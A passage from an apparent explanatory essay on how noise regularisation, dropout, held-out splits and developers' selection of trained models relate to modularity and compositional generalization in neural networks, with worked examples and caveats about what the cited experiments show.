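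What training rewards depends on how the examples are divided. If the held-out examples only contain new inputs for the same combination of parts, as in the hyperteacher experiments of Schug and colleagues, the score rewards quick adaptation to that combination. It rewards recombination only if the held-out examples combine the parts differently. Lake and Baroni's stream of artificial languages did this with a standard network that had no designed modules. Training can therefore reward recombination and produce it, at least in part, though no one has shown that the network became modular. The score still covers only the kinds of new combination that appear in the rounds.

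### Noise that breaks ties

Noise can favour modules for a reason unrelated to new data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* starts from the observation that the firing of real neurons is noisier when they are more active. It models this by adding noise with variance $\sigma^2 |h|^{\alpha}$ to a unit with activity $h$. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected loss by

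$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{k,i} W_{ki}^2\, |h_i|^{\alpha},$$

where $W_{ki}$ is the weight from hidden unit $i$ to output $k$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives noise of constant size, $\alpha = 1$ gives noise like that of a Poisson process, and $\alpha = 2$ gives noise in proportion to activity.

Suppose a small linear network copies two inputs through two hidden units. It can give each input its own unit, or it can store $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and undo the mixing afterwards. Without noise, both solutions copy the inputs perfectly, but noise can make one better than the other. For the input (1, 0), the separate units have activities of 1 and 0, and the mixed units have 0.71 each. With $\alpha = 0$, the penalty is the same for both. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $\sigma^2$ for the separate units and $1.41\sigma^2$ for the mixed ones. For the input (1, 1), also with $\alpha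 = 1$, the order reverses, with $2\sigma^2$ for the separate units and $1.41\sigma^2$ for the mixed ones. Which solution is better therefore depends on the data. In the paper's simulations, Poisson noise made a linear network modular when only one input was active at a time.

Nonlinear networks didn't need such special inputs. The main simulations used networks with four inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Each input determined one output through its own random curve. Networks trained without noise, or with noise of constant size, mixed the four inputs and later separated them again. With $\alpha = 1$ or $\alpha = 2$, they developed four separate channels. More noise separated the channels more cleanly but made the outputs less accurate.

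The researchers then replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form, summed over layers, and got the same structure. Dropout also produced this structure, because switching off units at random creates noise whose variance grows with the square of their activity, but an ordinary penalty on squared weights did not. The summed penalty worked with ReLU-like units, but much less well with units whose output levels off for large inputs.

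The network could also learn a division that wasn't present in its inputs. When the task required mixing two inputs before applying the curves, the network mixed them in the first layer and kept four channels from there on. When the mixing came after the curves, it happened in the last layer.

In all these cases, selection acts on robustness. A network that mixes inputs relies on exact cancellation later, and noise disrupts that cancellation. With noise added at test time, networks trained with the penalty were more accurate than networks trained with ordinary weight decay, provided there had been enough training data for modules to form.

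### Whether the modules that emerge generalize

The paper's tests of generalization used different networks, whose modules the researchers built in. Modular networks trained on two quadrants of a bell-shaped function usually extended it to the other two, while fully connected and bottleneck networks didn't. The bottleneck network had the same narrow middle as the modular one, but its first stage mixed the inputs, so a narrow middle wasn't enough for networks to generalize this way.

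The researchers also varied how much of the circle of inputs was used for training, from none to all of it. The modular network typically found the right function once training covered half the circle, while the others approached it only as the held-out region shrank to nothing. Results were similar for randomly chosen waves with scattered patches held out.

All three networks trained with ordinary weight decay, so these results show what modules do once they exist. Nobody trained an undivided network on two quadrants with the noise penalty and tested it on the other two. The emergent channels could in principle help with new combinations, because if no path leads from input 2 to output 1, a new pairing of inputs 1 and 2 can't disturb output 1. But these channels formed in networks trained on inputs from the whole range, which left no missing combinations to test.

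More experiments may not fill this gap. Channels emerged only after training on a number of examples that grew exponentially with the number of inputs, and training that thorough leaves few new combinations. Emergent modules would be more useful on a later task that divides in the same way but has less data. The researchers suggest that evolution might have prepared brains for learning in this way.

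A LessWrong post titled *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* makes the stronger claim that dropout and penalties on weights improve generalization *because* they increase modularity. The noise study supports the claim that dropout increases modularity, but not that penalties on squared weights do. To establish that the increased modularity improves generalization, an experimenter would have to apply the same regularization while preventing modules from forming, and see whether the improvement disappeared.

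### Choosing among trained models

Developers can select for generalization even when gradient descent can't, by training several models and keeping the one that does best on validation data. In Bahdanau and colleagues' experiments with MAC networks, 3 of 15 runs generalized, and those three had also divided the task correctly. A developer who validated on unseen pairs would keep one of those three, so better generalization would be the reason for selecting a model with a clearer division of labour. If each run has a one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% with five runs and 89% with ten.

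Selecting models this way works only on variation that training already produces. Among 1,000 trained models, a one-in-a-hundred solution is almost certain to appear, but a one-in-a-billion solution is still very unlikely to, and modular solutions can be extremely rare among those that fit the data. The validation set also has to contain the right kind of novelty. On a random sample of familiar pairs, nearly all the MAC runs would have scored well, and the developer would have had no reason to prefer the three good ones.

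Selection by developers can also accumulate, because they carry successful architectures and training methods over to the next model. If developers keep testing how well networks handle new combinations, and modular networks keep doing better, selection could over many rounds favour designs whose networks tend to become modular. But developers can also choose a modular design for other benefits first, as they did with mixture-of-experts models, which they adopted mainly to save computation.
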